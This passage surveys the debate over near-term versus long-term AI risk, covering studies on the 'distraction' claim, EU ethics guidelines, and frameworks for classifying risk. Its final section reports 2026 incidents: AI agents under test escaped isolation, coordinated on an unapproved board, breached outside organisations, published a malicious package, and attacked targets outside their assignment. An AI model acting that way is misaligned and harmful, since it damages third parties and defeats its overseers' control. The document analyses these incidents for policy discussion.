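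Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that decisions about present systems could shape what was possible later. If governments get used to secrecy and rivalry while AI is weak, they will find it harder to cooperate when it is powerful.

Shared work can't remove every conflict. A laboratory with one vacancy must still choose between a specialist in discrimination and a specialist in systems that might deceive their operators. The two concerns can also require opposite policies. Controlling access to a powerful model centrally makes it harder for criminals to misuse, but also harder for outsiders to check for bias. Baum advised people to emphasise near-term AI in practice, because researchers and policymakers were more interested in it. Futurists who followed this advice might gain allies but neglect problems found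 only in much more capable systems.

### Testing the distraction claim

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, and registered their analysis plans in advance. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then asked participants how much various dangers of AI concerned them.

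Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about AI catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without reducing their concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against the argument that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present problems. Overall, participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones.

This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary people must worry less about one danger to worry more about another. But reading a few headlines is different from years of news coverage, and participants, as in the 2019 survey, could rate every problem as serious. Ministers have limited time, and a foundation can't spend the same million dollars on two problems. The distraction claim is strongest when it is about such decision-makers, whom Hoes and Gilardi did not study.

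### The European expert group

In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts to write ethical guidelines for AI. Their draft, published that December, listed present and long-term dangers together in a section on "critical concerns": identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass as human, government scoring of citizens, lethal autonomous weapons and "potential longer-term concerns". In a footnote, the experts acknowledged that they disagreed about how far these areas raised concerns, and asked the public for comments.

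In the paragraph on longer-term concerns, the group mentioned artificial consciousness, machines that act as moral agents, and general AI that repeatedly improves itself without supervision. It said these developments seemed very distant and perhaps very improbable, but that their possible impact justified some research. In the final text of April 2019, the group kept a shorter paragraph calling for regular assessments. It moved the examples to a footnote, which added that many people considered them unrealistic.

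Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, complained in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that the guidelines were vague and ignored long-term risks. He exaggerated the second point, since the guidelines still had a paragraph on those risks, though it required no action. He had a stronger case about the "red lines" he had helped draft, which were uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens. He said that members from industry and others wanted a more positive document, and that the group replaced the red lines with "concerns".

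The claim that worrying about future machines distracts from present dangers doesn't fit this case well, because the group weakened the guidelines' language on both. If Metzinger's account is right, the main conflict was over whether to set firm limits.

### Four questions instead of one

Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone thought that "near-term" and "long-term" combined several different questions. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), they separated four dimensions on which people's priorities can differ. The surveillance of citizens by an authoritarian government shows why this helps:

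| Dimension | What it asks | Surveillance by an authoritarian government |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Does the danger come from current AI or much more advanced AI? | Current face recognition is enough |
| Impacts | Will the effects come soon or much later? | Arrests begin at once, but the government might stay in power for generations |
| Certainty | Is the danger well understood or speculative? | Arrests are documented, but nobody knows whether AI could make a government impossible to remove |
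| Extremity | How large could the harm be? | From one person in prison to the loss of freedom for a whole population |

Surveillance is a near-term concern by the usual definition, because the technology exists. But someone who cares mainly about humanity's distant future could also have good reason to work on it, since a repressive worldwide government that relied on it could be an existential catastrophe without killing everyone. Two people might therefore agree that surveillance is urgent, one because of the people imprisoned today and the other because it could lead to such a government. They may want different safeguards, but labeling them "presentist" and "futurist" would hide how much they agree on.

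People can use the four dimensions to see whether they disagree about facts or about values. To choose what to work on, they still have to decide how much a harm that is certain to affect thousands matters compared with a small chance of harm to billions.

### Catastrophes without superintelligence

Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger also rejected the two-sided picture. In 2018 they complained that public debate centred on two subjects, unemployment and the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary superintelligence that destroys the world in pursuit of an arbitrary goal. Their *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* sorted several dozen ways AI might cause human extinction or end civilisation.

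They used two main criteria. One was how powerful the AI was, from narrow systems like those of 2018, through "young" AI slightly above human level, to "mature" AI that had taken over the world. The other was whether the disaster resulted from decisions by people, the AI, both together, or many competing parties. In one scenario, narrow AI helps terrorists with dangerous biotechnology. In another, a computer virus with some AI writes convincing emails, spreads to many kinds of machine and turns billions of robots against people.

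These scenarios combine present or imminent technology with the worst possible outcome, so people who expect catastrophe only from superintelligence could easily miss them. Turchin and Denkenberger called such risks "orphaned" and thought some had been lost in the conflict between opposing groups of researchers. Their list is useful for finding neglected possibilities but not for setting priorities, because they left estimating the probabilities to future work. Some scenarios are also far less plausible than others. The robot virus, for example, needs billions of capable robots, which still do not exist.

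Under their criterion of responsibility, most prevention should focus on an accident's main cause, though they accepted that accidents usually have several. For the Uber crash, they suggested improving the car's ability to recognise pedestrians. This overlooks the company's own decisions, as do Amodei and colleagues' five categories.

In *Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe thought that people who sorted dangers into accidents and misuse concentrated on the last step before the harm. They used the term "structural risk" for danger that comes from the way a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. Such risk can lead to disaster even if every machine works and nobody wants to do harm.

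Nuclear weapons are their clearest example. A country is less likely to attack a nuclear power if it expects some of its enemy's missiles to survive and hit back. If AI became good enough at analysing sensor data to find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, each government might fear losing its missiles in a surprise attack, and in a crisis it would have a reason to fire first. This danger comes from the software working as intended, so better engineering wouldn't help.

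Structural risk includes both present and long-term dangers, since competition can make a company release a biased product today or an uncontrollable one later. But almost every harm has some social cause, so "structure" can come to mean everything that led to a harm. The idea is most useful when someone can identify a particular pressure and a way to reduce it, such as an agreement between rivals. The closest item to structural risk on the 2019 survey's list was competition between the United States and China, which researchers rated lowest.

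### The agent break-ins of 2026

In 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, entered outside computer systems without permission. The best-documented case took place in July, during a test of hacking skills at OpenAI. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet, but some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The research organisation METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved. About 700 joined the attack, and METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

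Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that the company had disclosed a fourth incident.

Many people who feared a long-term catastrophe can see these cases as early confirmation of their argument. The agents pursued a goal by means their operators had not authorised. They also gained access to computers without permission, much as Russell predicted in his second point. None of this required consciousness or malice. On this reading, loss of control is already happening, though not yet on the scale they feared.

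Others can see these incidents as ordinary accidents. The companies had told the agents to hack something and had failed to close off the test environment, so the agents did what they were trained to do, but in the wrong place. Security engineers already know how to separate networks and limit access. No one has shown that the agents wanted to survive or to gain power for its own sake, and the known damage was very small compared with a catastrophe. Competition may also have led companies to test dangerous systems before they could contain them, which would make the incidents partly a structural problem.

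A test by the UK's AI Security Institute makes it harder to blame careless preparation alone. The Next Web reported in September that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, in a full simulation and with the model's safeguards against hacking switched off. The model attacked targets outside its assignment, unprompted, in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for an earlier OpenAI model. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the result suggests that more skilled models don't automatically respect limits better.

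The two readings have much in common on Prunkl and Whittlestone's dimensions. Both sides can agree that the systems exist, the effects were immediate and the break-ins happened. They disagree about extremity, because nobody knows whether the same behaviour in a more capable system would lead to a larger security incident or to something people could not stop. For now, both have reason to ask for many of the same measures, including properly isolated tests, complete records of what agents do and investigations by outsiders. They would disagree about whether developers should stop building more capable agents until those measures work.
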